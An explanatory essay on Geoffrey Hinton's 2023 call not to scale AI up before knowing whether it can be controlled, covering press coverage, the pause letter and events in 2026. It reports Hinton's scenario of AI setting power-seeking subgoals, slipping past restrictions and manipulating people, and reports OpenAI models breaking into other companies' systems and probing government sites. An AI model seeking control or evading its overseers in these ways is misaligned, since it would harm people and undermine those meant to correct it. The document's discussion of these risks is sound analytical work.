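# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 call not to scale up AI before knowing whether it can be controlled

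## The New York Times interview and what the sentence says

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-born computer scientist, long based in Toronto, whose research on neural networks underlies the AI systems now in general use. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an interview in which he explained why he was leaving Google after a decade there. Near the end he said that "they" should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. This eighteen-word remark ("the sentence" from here on) is less definite than a call to slow or stop AI development, which is how many people took it.

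A neural network is a mathematical system made of simple, connected units. It learns a skill by analysing data and changing the strengths of the connections, called weights. Hinton took up the idea as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when it was in disrepute, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM. In the 1980s he and his colleagues proposed backpropagation, a procedure for working out how to change each weight so that the network makes smaller errors. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that could identify common objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million the next year, and Hinton worked there part-time until 2023, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and received a Nobel Prize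 in physics in 2024.

OpenAI, a San Francisco company where Sutskever was now chief scientist, released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and Google, whose core business is search, rushed to release its own chatbot, Bard.

Much of the improvement in these systems came from *scaling up*, making AI more capable by training larger models (networks with more weights) on more data with more computing power. This has continued since. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, computing power has grown exponentially since 2012, and the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025. Scaling up had also changed Hinton's mind. He had thought that networks trained on text handled language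 less well than people do, but he began to doubt this in 2022, when Google and OpenAI built systems that used far more data.

About a month before the interview appeared, other researchers had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), hereafter the pause letter. It called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

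The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with backing from Elon Musk, dates the letter 22 March 2023, though it seems to have reached the public about a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* says Bengio signed on 29 March, and Korn, in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, says the letter was published two weeks after GPT-4 was announced. More than 1,000 people signed at first. The letter had 27,565 signatures on 5 May, according to a copy the Institute made that day, and 31,810 in August 2026. John Hopfield, with whom Hinton would later share the Nobel Prize, also signed. Hinton did not, because he thought a pause was unrealistic.

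### The interview and the passage

Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, interviewed Hinton at length in the dining room of his Toronto home in the last week of April 2023. Hinton, then 75, had given Google notice earlier that month. The article, Metz (May 2023), came out on 1 May under the title *“The Godfather of A.I.” Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*. Much of it covers more immediate dangers than a loss of control, including an internet so full of false photos, videos and text that ordinary people cannot tell what is true, and chatbots that replace paralegals and translators. The sentence is at the end of the article's third-to-last paragraph.

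Before quoting the sentence, Metz summarizes Hinton's argument about regulation. Hinton believes the race between Google, Microsoft and others will grow into a global race that only some sort of global regulation could stop. But such regulation may be impossible because, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can know whether a company or a country is working on AI in secret. He thinks the best hope is for the world's leading scientists to collaborate on ways to control the technology. Metz then quotes him directly as saying that "they" should not "scale this up more until they have understood whether they can control ...".

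Only that remark is in Hinton's own words, and Metz paraphrases the rest of the argument. He marks most of the paraphrase with "he said" or "Dr. Hinton believes", but not the statement about the best hope, so readers have to infer that it is Hinton's opinion too. It very probably is, since a few days later Hinton told Bennett and Cuevas of PBS NewsHour that he had gone public to draw more resources and "many more creative scientists" into the problem. Metz does not give the question Hinton was answering or what Hinton had said just before. Reporters have to compress long conversations, and there is no sign that Metz did it carelessly. But he chose the order of the passage, and that matters because the subject of the quotation is a pronoun, so readers rely on the surrounding text to tell whom it refers to.

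### The wording

Hinton's sentence doesn't specify who "they" are. The last people Metz mentions before the quotation are the world's leading scientists, and some journalists take "they" to mean them. *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), the German broadcaster DW's account of the interview, says "scientists" should not expand AI further. But scaling up is done by companies rather than by scientists as a body, since companies own the computers and pay for the training runs, and much of Metz's article is about companies. Reading "they" as "labs" is probably close to what Hinton had in mind, though the word isn't in his sentence.

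The two readings are also closer than they look, because Hinton expected the people building the systems to be the ones who would learn how to control them. In an interview on 9 May, PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he argued that philosophers speculating from outside would not get far, and that the developers would have to run "lots of little experiments" on a system while they were building it and before it was out of control. If "they" means the developers all three times, then the people who want to scale up also decide whether they understand enough to do so. The signatories of the pause letter, by contrast, wanted outsiders to check.

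Hinton's account of the experiments also makes his condition harder to apply. If researchers learn about control by experimenting on systems as they develop them, a complete stop to scaling up would leave them only existing models to experiment on. Those may be enough, since GPT-4 was still new and poorly understood in May 2023. But Hinton judged that GPT-4 was not more intelligent than people, and it is unclear how much researchers could learn from it about controlling a system that was.

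The word "more" limits his objection to further scaling. He did not suggest that anyone withdraw ChatGPT or GPT-4, or stop using them. Read literally, the sentence also doesn't cover research that improves a system without making it bigger. The pause letter set a similar limit, with its threshold just above GPT-4.

Hinton's condition for scaling up AI was understanding "whether" it can be controlled, and the answer might be no. Had he said "how to control it", only success would have met the condition. Taken literally, his wording would allow scaling up to resume after a firm no, which is plainly not what he meant. The natural reading is that a no would be a reason not to resume, but his sentence leaves this open, even though it is the case that worried him most.

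He also left out the details that would turn the opinion into a policy. He set no time limit, proposed no test by which anyone could show that they understood whether AI could be controlled, and named nobody to judge the result or enforce it. The pause letter is much more specific, with its six months, its threshold, its outside auditors and its appeal to governments. It also contains a condition like his, since its signatories wanted powerful systems built "only once we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Hinton's sentence is stricter in one way, because his condition could hold for decades, or for ever, rather than six months. In practice it is far weaker, because it gives nobody anything to do by any date.

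Hinton used "should" to give advice, not to make a forecast. Elsewhere in the same article, Metz reports Hinton's view that the competition between the technology giants might be impossible to stop. Hinton could hold that view and still mean his advice, just as a doctor can sincerely tell a patient not to smoke while fully expecting him to keep smoking.

### Why Hinton doubted control

Hinton used "control" to mean that people keep the power to decide what AI systems do, even when those systems are more intelligent than people. He told PBS that the "existential threat" was the chance that AI systems would become more intelligent than people and take over from them. He distinguished this threat from lost jobs and fake videos, which he also considered serious.

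The worry was fairly new to Hinton. For decades he had assumed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but by May 2023 he was tentatively saying 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. PaLM, a Google language model, shook him because it could explain why a joke was funny. He was also shaken that chatbots held thousands of times more knowledge than any one person with only about a trillion connections, compared with some 100 trillion in a human brain. This suggested to him that they had a better way of learning, though the inference is loose because chatbots are also trained on far more text than any person could read. The third thing that shook him was that many copies of one model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by sharing their weights. He estimated that they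 share trillions of bits a second, compared with a few hundred for people, who have to use sentences.

Hinton's first reason for doubting that people could control machines, if they became more intelligent than people, was that there is almost no precedent for it. Within a few days, he gave slightly different versions of this claim. He told CNN that there were "very few examples" of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one, while Fortune (2023) quotes him telling the Guardian that he knew of none. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), an interview for the Spectator, he allowed exactly one, a mother controlled by her baby. The baby gets its way because the mother cannot stand its crying and cares about its welfare. He added that the gap in intelligence between them is small compared with the one he expected between people and machines.

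This argument rests on a short list of cases and does not prove much by itself. In none of them did the less intelligent party design the more intelligent one, so the past may be a poor guide in either direction. LeCun, Hinton's fellow Turing laureate, rejected the step from intelligence to domination outright, telling MIT Technology Review, in remarks quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that machines will not dominate people simply because they are smarter. Still, the exception suggests that the outcome depends on what the stronger party cares about. Hinton later built on it, arguing that AI needs something like a mother's instincts, as Zhao (2025) reports in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

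His other reason answers LeCun's objection more directly, since it explains why a machine with no lust for power might seek power anyway. People give an AI system a goal. To make it efficient, they also let it set subgoals, the intermediate steps on the way, much as a traveller with a flight to catch first sets about finding a taxi. Most subgoals serve only one purpose. Getting more control is different because it helps with nearly any goal, so a capable system is likely to hit on it whatever task it has. Hinton's illustration for Lazarus was a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping his spoon so that his mother will pick it up. The baby is learning to control her, and with that control come other things he wants. The idea did not originate with Hinton. Among the references in the pause letter is a 2022 paper by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith with the title *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential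 Risk?*

This scenario doesn't require anyone to intend harm, though Hinton thought some people would. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) reports his example of a leader like Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to create their own subgoals. At a conference two days after the Times article, Hinton said his big worry was that someone would build this ability into AI "sooner or later". *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown) adds his remark that systems like ChatGPT could already create their own subgoals to some extent.

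The argument about subgoals gives a reason a system might seek control, but it doesn't show that the system would succeed. Hinton based that claim on the system's greater intelligence. He told CNN that a system that can program could find ways around the restrictions people place on it. It could also manipulate people, having read Machiavelli and every novel ever written. Adults would be as easy for it to manipulate as a two-year-old who is asked whether he wants the peas or the cauliflower and doesn't notice that he could refuse both. How far a system could do this depends on how much more intelligent than people it becomes and on what else its designers have built in, and Hinton had no measurements of either.

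Hinton told PBS that there might be no way to control a superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks), but "we just don't know". When Lazarus pressed him for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity, he first declined to give a number, then said 50 per cent. He reasoned, in what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal, that this is the number to give when there are two alternatives and you have very little understanding of what is going on.

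## How the interview was reported and what Hinton corrected

Other news outlets began retelling the New York Times interview within hours. In a sample of seventeen articles from May 2023, only five quoted Hinton's sentence about not scaling up AI. All five kept its condition, the clause that starts with "until". Hardly any coverage included Hinton's hope that leading scientists would collaborate on control, which Metz had placed directly before the sentence.

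### How the sentence travelled

The games magazine PC Gamer gave Hinton's sentence on scaling up AI the most prominence, quoting it in full in the headline of *'Godfather of Deep Learning' quits Google and warns of AI dangers*. The writer took it as advice to scientists to go more slowly and deliberately, and doubted that they would.

Prakash's (2023) Fortune article, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, put regret and "bad actors" in the headline but quoted Hinton's sentence in full further down, paraphrasing it as a call for companies to "think before scaling" AI further. This is milder than what Hinton said, because a company can think hard about control, fail to understand it and scale up anyway. Gizmodo's *After Quitting Google, ‘Godfather of AI’ Is Now Warning of Its Dangers* made the sentence sound harsher by contrasting it with Robert Oppenheimer's remarks about pursuing science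 for its own sake, as if Hinton were renouncing his work.

News agencies probably mattered more than any single outlet, because newspapers and broadcasters around the world reprint their stories. Agence France-Presse (AFP) quoted most of the sentence, but only in the last paragraph of the version TRT World ran as *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to warn of tech dangers* (2023). A shorter version, The Daily Star's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google*, ends well before that point. Reuters left the sentence out of the story behind Inquirer's *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023). The Associated Press left it out of two stories, which ran as The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* and O'Brien (2023), *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*. CNN also left it out of a story that KERO, a California television station,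 reprinted as *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'*.

Many of these outlets led with danger in general, as did the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* and Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google to speak about AI's dangers* (2023). Taylor led with the "nightmare scenario" of machines that seek power. Leaving the sentence out was not necessarily careless, since the resignation was the news and the BBC had its own interview with Hinton to quote.

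News outlets reported the remark about collaboration less faithfully. PC Gamer reduced it to "it falls to the science community to take action". AFP and DW kept only the word "scientists" and made it the subject of the sentence. An undated Spiel Times article, *Why did the ‘Godfather of AI’ quit Google?*, keeps the idea of collaboration but changes Metz's "best hope" to "the only solution".

AFP also seems to have made a mistake when it reported that Hinton had told the New York Times that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". Those words come from the pause letter, which Hinton had declined to sign, and CNN attributed them correctly. The misattribution spread to DW, The Daily Star and the opening summary of the South China Morning Post's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton quits Google to warn the world*.

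Even without that mistake, readers could easily have taken him for a supporter of the letter. Fourteen of the seventeen articles mention it or similar appeals, but only four of those report that Hinton had not signed. Four more omit this but report his doubts about a pause: the BBC's, one by Deseret News, and two later ones, which are Daniel (2023), *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, and an opinion piece by a philosopher, Silk (2023), *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*. The other six mention both his warning and the letter without distinguishing his position from the letter's.

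| Article | Date (May 2023) | The sentence | That Hinton did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash | 1 | whole | yes |
| Neowin | 1 | no | letter not mentioned |
| KERO (CNN) | early May | no | no |
| PC Gamer | early May | whole, in headline and text | yes |
| Gizmodo | early May | whole, with "AI" for "this" | no |
| The Daily Star (AFP) | early May | no | letter not mentioned |
| Smithsonian Magazine | early May | no | yes |
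| BBC | 2 | no | no, but reports his doubts |
| TRT World (AFP) | 2 | most of it, with "until" | yes |
| DW | 2 | only from "until" on | no |
| Inquirer (Reuters) | 2 | no | letter not mentioned |
| Taylor | 2 | no | no |
| Deseret News | 3 | no | no, but reports his doubts |
| The Christian Science Monitor (AP) | 3 | no | no |
| O'Brien (AP) | 3 | no | no |
| Daniel | 8 | no | no, but reports his doubts |
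| Silk | 17 | no | no, but reports his doubts |

### Three readings

People have interpreted Hinton's remark as a call to halt AI now, a condition on scaling it up further, or a plea for joint research on control. Each interpretation has some support in the text.

Hinton said that scaling up should wait until "they" understood whether they could control AI, and he believed that nobody understood this yet. His advice therefore amounted to a temporary halt, but only to scaling up. Anyone who followed it in May 2023 would have cancelled the next, larger training run. Silk went well beyond this by writing that Hinton had "condemned the technology" and by counting him as part of "a growing call for a halt on AI development". A few paragraphs later, Silk reported that Hinton wanted development to continue.

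The most literal reading of Hinton's sentence is that it sets a condition on further scaling. This reading accounts for "more" and "until" without guessing what he thought of AI in general. It is less moderate than it sounds, because it would stop less work than a halt but sets no time limit, so the stop would be no shorter.

The interpretation of Hinton's sentence as a plea for joint research has the least support in the sentence itself, which mentions neither research nor collaboration, and the most in Metz's introduction to it. Hinton summed up his message in much the same way that week in Brindle (2023), *Geoffrey Hinton – Exclusive Q&A on the Future of AI*, an interview published by Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm in which he invests. He said he was glad that his message that "we should be thinking hard about how to contain a superintelligence" was getting through. Brown reports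 that Hinton again asked people to "get together and think hard" about the problem at the EmTech Digital conference on 3 May.

Hinton probably wanted most of all to encourage research on control. But he also objected to larger models, which he didn't need to do if he wanted only research. His sentence is therefore best read as a condition on scaling, which he stated while arguing for research.

### What Hinton corrected

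Hinton first complained about the article on the day it was published, tweeting that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". In fact he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". Eight of the seventeen articles include some of this tweet, more than include his sentence about scaling up. Hinton had read the article closely enough to object to an implication and was willing to name the reporter, so if he thought Metz had misquoted him on scaling up, this was the obvious time to say so.

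Two days later, at EmTech Digital, Hinton said that Metz had pressed him to express regret, that he had eventually admitted to "slight regrets", and that these had been reported simply as regrets. Metz seems to have kept some of the qualification, since Smithsonian Magazine summarises him as writing that Hinton "partly regrets" his advance. Other reports dropped the qualification. In Prakash's headline, Hinton regrets his life's work, and the BBC reported that he "now regretted his work". Five days after Hinton's correction, Daniel still wrote that Hinton regretted much of his work.

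Neither complaint was about what should happen to AI. Hinton had begun to speak more plainly about that on 2 May, when he told the BBC that AI would bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term, "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff". In a tweet on 5 May, he again said that because the possible benefit was so great, people should keep developing AI "but also put comparable resources into making sure it's safe".

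On 8 May, Hinton told WIRED that many headlines had said he wanted AI stopped now. "I've never said that," he said. He wanted development to continue, with equal effort going into preventing the harm it might do.

Headlines saying that Hinton called for a halt to AI development are hard to find. Among the news reports, PC Gamer's headline comes closest, and it consists of his own words. In the title of a piece published nine days after the WIRED interview, Silk asks whether AI development should be stopped but doesn't attribute an answer to Hinton. *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits job at Google* (Shirreff, 2023) is a more typical headline. Specialists don't seem to have heard a call for a halt either. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Geoffrey Hinton quits google over risks posed by AI*, British academics discuss false information, regulation and whether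 machines could really take over. Those who respond directly to Hinton's warnings, including Tony Cohn of Leeds and Noel Sharkey of Sheffield, don't treat him as asking for AI to be stopped.

He may have seen headlines that this small sample missed or that editors changed after publication, as they often do. He may also have been reacting to questions people asked him. In the Radical Ventures interview, for example, Brindle asked whether research on applying AI to problems such as disease and climate change should be stopped. Hinton's complaint makes more sense as a description of how people had understood him than as a count of headlines.

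Taken literally, his statement to WIRED doesn't contradict the sentence. He had asked for a condition on scaling up, and he denied having asked for AI to be stopped. A company could keep its models at their present size and still make them more reliable and use them in medicine. He told Brindle that he would "hate to see" the helpful applications slowed down. But in 2023 larger training runs were a main route to better models, and few people who heard him say that development should continue would have guessed that he meant development without scaling up.

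A more serious conflict concerns the order of events. In the sentence, understanding comes before scaling up. In the tweet of 5 May and the WIRED interview, development and safety work go on at the same time, and he asks for effort on safety without requiring that it succeed. If a company spent half its budget on safety, learned nothing about whether it could control its next model, and trained the model anyway, it would have done what Hinton asked in the tweet but gone against what he told Metz. He had even given a reason for developing first, saying in a radio interview on 2 May, quoted by Deseret News, that people needed to develop these systems "so we can figure out what the problems are".

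The sentence and Hinton's later remarks differ partly because the sentence was about what would be desirable and the remarks were about what was feasible. But his view of what would be desirable also wavered that week. On 3 May, between the BBC interview and the tweet, he allowed that stopping might be rational. In the tweet he also wrote "should", and he gave the benefit of AI as his reason, without mentioning whether anyone could stop it.

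The most likely explanation is that Hinton put the point more strongly in a long conversation with Metz than he did once he saw how people were taking it. The tweet, which he wrote himself and repeated in substance to WIRED, is therefore the better guide to the policy he was prepared to defend in May 2023. The remark about scaling up still counts, though. Hinton disputed Metz's account of his motive and his regret, and what others made of his views on stopping AI, but there is no sign that he ever disowned the remark or said that Metz had misquoted it.

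## Why he did not sign the pause letter

Between 1 and 9 May 2023, Hinton explained at least five times why he had not signed the pause letter. He first said, according to Metz's article in the New York Times, that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left his job. In the later interviews he talked about the pause itself, and far more about whether it could happen than whether it would be good.

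### His explanations in order

The reason he gave Metz fits what he later told PBS, that it isn't honest to take a company's money and ignore its interests when talking to the media. But it can't be the whole explanation. Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* reports that researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory that shares a parent company with Google, signed the letter. Hinton was a vice president, so his signature would have drawn more press attention than theirs. But the letter was still gathering signatures after he left Google, and he didn't sign it then either.

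On 2 May he gave CNN a different reason, which Korn quotes: "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". He described the letter as a petition "saying we should stop working on AI", which is more than the signatories had asked for. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, complained of "a lot of misunderstanding" of this kind. Hinton may only have been speaking loosely on television, but the difference matters to his argument because stopping all AI work is much harder than postponing a few very large training runs.

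The next day, at EmTech Digital, he came closest to endorsing a halt. He said that stopping might be "a rational thing to do" but was not going to happen, so it was "silly" to sign petitions asking for it. The host remarked that Hinton had opposed a moratorium some months earlier. The letter was only about five weeks old, so either the host was imprecise about the date or Hinton had taken this position before the letter existed. Either way, the remark suggests that he already held the objection before he left Google, rather than coming up with it afterwards to explain why he hadn't signed.

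Hinton told Reuters on 5 May that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". In the same interview he compared AI with climate change, where the remedy is easy to name: "you just stop burning carbon". With AI, he said, it was "not at all clear what you should do". Yet four days earlier Metz had quoted him recommending an obvious equivalent for AI, to stop training larger models. He had presumably set it aside because he thought nobody would do it. But people keep burning carbon for much the same reasons, and he still recommended that they stop.

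By 9 May his view of the letter had softened slightly. He told PBS that it was "maybe a sensible way of getting media attention", but that a pause was not a sensible thing to ask for because "it just wasn't feasible".

### Why he thought nobody would pause

In these remarks, Hinton argues that stopping may be desirable because the danger is serious and fairly close, but that nobody will stop. Companies compete with each other, as do countries; governments want AI for weapons; and the technology is too useful in medicine and elsewhere for people to give it up. He therefore thinks campaigners should ask for something they might get.

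Hinton's example of competition between companies was Google and Microsoft. "If you're going to live in a capitalist system," Brown quotes him as saying, you can't stop the two from competing. The signatories did not dispute this, but saw it as a reason for a joint pause. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said it believed that the labs would like to pause but felt pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that less cautious companies had had an advantage since ChatGPT. He similarly suspected that many people inside these companies hoped for regulation that would bind everyone equally. If so, companies that won't pause alone because of competition might still agree to pause together.

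Competition between countries is harder to deal with, because no government has authority over all of them. The Institute replied that the pause would affect only the largest training runs, that nobody "wins" by building an uncontrollable system, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. This answer did not name China, though the question was plainly about it, and the letter names no country. The letter's listed signatories included one person from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the AI researcher Yi Zeng, who could not commit his government to anything.

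The point about six months is a good reply if America's lead was longer than that, which the Institute assumed without arguing for it. But it only defends a short pause. Hinton's condition in the New York Times had no time limit. If it took ten years to learn whether AI can be controlled, a country that ignored the condition would have ten years to catch up. His objection about China therefore applies more strongly to his own condition than to the letter he declined to sign.

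It also fits poorly with what he told PBS. He said companies and countries would collaborate against the existential threat because none of them wanted a superintelligence to take over, much as the two sides in the Cold War worked together to avoid nuclear war. China would then have the same reason as America to hold back. Perhaps he expected governments to cooperate on research into control, which requires little sacrifice, but refuse to slow down, which could lose them an advantage over a rival if the danger turned out to be smaller or more distant than he feared. He didn't spell this out, but it would make the two remarks consistent.

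Hinton saw AI's usefulness as a reason both that people would develop it and that they should. On PBS he predicted that people would develop it whatever anyone signed, because it would help doctors read scans, help engineers design materials for better solar cells, and improve flood prediction. He said he agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on this. In the tweet of 5 May, he gave the benefits as a reason why people should develop it. Asked at EmTech Digital about his investment in Cohere, a company that builds language models, he said he would keep it because such models had many helpful uses in medicine and elsewhere, according to AP's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*.

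The benefits Hinton named are a weak objection to the letter, because the signatories did not ask labs to stop most of those uses. They asked labs to spend the pause making existing systems more accurate and reliable. Bengio wanted public money for AI in health and climate research, which he thought people were far less likely to misuse than general systems. Hinton's examples would count against a pause only if reading scans or predicting floods depended on getting larger general models six months sooner, which wasn't obvious in 2023.

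Bengio told AP that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, and that the main difference was that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person". When asked whether the letter would persuade the technology giants to slow down, Bengio said that even a slim hope made it worth starting a public discussion. In response to the complaint that six months was too short to matter, he said that people could say the same of every effort against climate change, and that this was no reason to give up.

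He also pointed out that countries had managed to regulate nuclear weapons after the Second World War. The Institute cited a smaller precedent that more closely resembled a pause on AI. Scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and at the Asilomar conference in 1975 they agreed on rules for resuming them. But those scientists were not under pressure from shareholders or armies to deliver a product.

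So Hinton's forecast was reasonable, but it makes the petition "silly" only if people sign petitions solely to get what they ask for. Bengio signed partly to alert the public, and Hinton himself conceded that the letter might do that. His remaining objection was that campaigners should use the public's limited attention for a request that companies and governments might grant.

### Half the money for safety

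Hinton asked instead for a different split of the money spent on AI. He told PBS that roughly 99 per cent of it was going into developing AI and 1 per cent into studying the dangers, and that "it should be more like 50-50". He gave no source for the 99 per cent and prefaced it with "sort of", so it is best read as "almost all". For a company that spends 100 units on AI, the effect of a 50-50 split could differ considerably depending on where the safety money comes from.

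| | Development | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's estimate of the position in 2023 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Same total, split evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Development unchanged, safety raised to match | 99 | 99 | 198 |
| Total doubled, then split evenly | 100 | 100 | 200 |

If the total stays at 100, safety gets fifty times as much as before and development loses almost half its money, which would slow a company down considerably. But a company that raises enough new money to double its total can split it evenly and still spend slightly more on development than before, so it need not slow down at all.

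For a company with a growing budget, an even split sets development spending back by about one doubling. If the budget doubled every year, development spending would fall back by roughly a year and then climb at the old rate. Hinton offered the split as the realistic alternative to the letter, but this delay is longer than the letter's six months. The delay happens only once, and the split does not limit how large a model anyone may train after that.

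It is also unclear whether the proposal escapes his own objection to a pause. A company that moves half of a fixed budget to safety falls behind a rival that doesn't, and so does a country. But partial compliance with the proposal is still worth something. A company that raised safety's share of its budget from 1 per cent to 20 would do twenty times as much safety work as before, whatever its rivals did, while a pause that only one company observes may change little.

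Outsiders would struggle to check the split, however, because much spending serves both purposes. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimated that the company's new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Monitoring guards against models that misbehave, but it also allows the company to go on developing stronger ones, so the spending could be counted under either heading.

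### The sentence and the letter side by side

The pause letter called for a lasting condition on developing powerful AI, and for a six-month pause as a first step towards meeting it. Hinton's sentence resembles the condition but does not call for a pause.

The signatories' condition is also more demanding than Hinton's. He asked only that developers understand whether they can control AI. The signatories wanted confidence about all of its effects, including those on jobs and on the truth of what people read, and greater confidence where the possible effects were larger. Their safety protocols were to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard borrowed from criminal trials, and developers would bear the burden of proof.

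The letter and Hinton's call are closer on scaling than his refusal to sign suggests. The signatories quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point the most advanced labs might need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. They added, "That point is now." Hinton could have accepted this as a version of his own view that specified when to act.

Hinton disagreed with the letter over how a pause would be carried out. The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it. It also called for officials to track large pools of computing power, and the Future of Life Institute later suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of computation. Tracking computers would partly address Hinton's worry about secret work on AI, because very large training runs need huge numbers of chips, but it would depend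 on other governments letting inspectors in.

The signatories' fallback, a government moratorium, would probably not have satisfied Hinton either, because the objection about China he had made on CNN also applies to a moratorium in one country.

### Saying "should not" about something unavoidable

Hinton could mean his advice and still expect companies to ignore it. Philosophers often hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. His advice is largely consistent with that principle if the "they" in it means many companies, because each company can cancel its own next training run even though it cannot make the others cancel theirs.

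Hinton's sentence leaves open whether a company should stop if it would be acting alone, which is the decision each company faces. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones may build the same models. Stopping can therefore be good advice for the group without being good advice for each company alone. The pause letter's signatories tried to address this by asking all the key actors to stop together.

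Hinton said to a newspaper what he would not sign in a letter. If asking for the infeasible is silly, his statement seems sillier than the letter, since it has no time limit. He was probably giving Metz an opinion, while the signatories were making a demand. People can say what they think would be best without expecting anyone to act on it, but a demand makes sense only if someone might agree to it.

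Hinton believed that developers learn about control by experimenting, which gave him a reason to call a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. He made the point about experimenting in the PBS interview, but when the interviewer later asked why he hadn't signed the letter, he talked only about feasibility. The signatories had a partial answer to the argument about experimenting, since they wanted labs to spend the six months working on the models they already had.

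### What happened

Hinton correctly predicted that no six-month pause would follow the letter. For three years, one could easily have concluded that he was also right about the reason.

Then, in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". A month earlier its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI now had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training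 of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

These pauses were far smaller than the one Hinton had called unrealistic. One company stopped some of its work for about two weeks at a time, after a scare, and decided for itself when to resume. Its rivals did not have to follow, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic was saying at the time of the August announcement that it did not need to slow down. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by mid-September some leading AI executives objected to a coordinated slowdown while several others backed one, though backing it in public is still far from carrying it out.

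Governments later behaved much as one would expect from Hinton's 2023 remarks. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on the dangers of AI, but shortly afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead.

OpenAI's pauses count against the strongest form of Hinton's argument, that competition makes any stop impossible. A leading company stopped while its rivals kept going, and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. Two weeks is too short to show that a company could pause for six months. But the pauses suggest that companies' willingness to stop depends on how frightened they are, which can change quickly. In 2023 Hinton had talked as if that willingness were fixed.

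OpenAI's hold on its largest run resembles Hinton's call more than the pause letter. The company set no end date. It wanted more evidence that its models behave as intended before proceeding, and meanwhile it ran training and tests on a smaller scale. Developers can evidently keep experimenting while they postpone scaling up, which removes much of the conflict between Hinton's condition and his view of how people learn about control. Nobody yet knows how far lessons from smaller runs apply to the larger one.

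## What he has signed and supported since

On 30 May 2023, four weeks after the New York Times published his call, Hinton signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, issued by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The signatories wanted the world to give this risk the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask anyone to stop, slow down or accept a rule, which presumably made it easier for Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, to sign too. The statement also suited Hinton, since it raised the alarm without requesting anything he expected companies to refuse. Over the next three years he supported real restrictions, but hardly ever on scaling up itself.

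### A power to halt

In November 2023 Hinton told the New Yorker that stopping AI development might be sensible but that it was "far too late". By then he had helped write proposals that would let governments stop some of it. He, Bengio and about two dozen other researchers had released a draft that October, and the journal Science published the final version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

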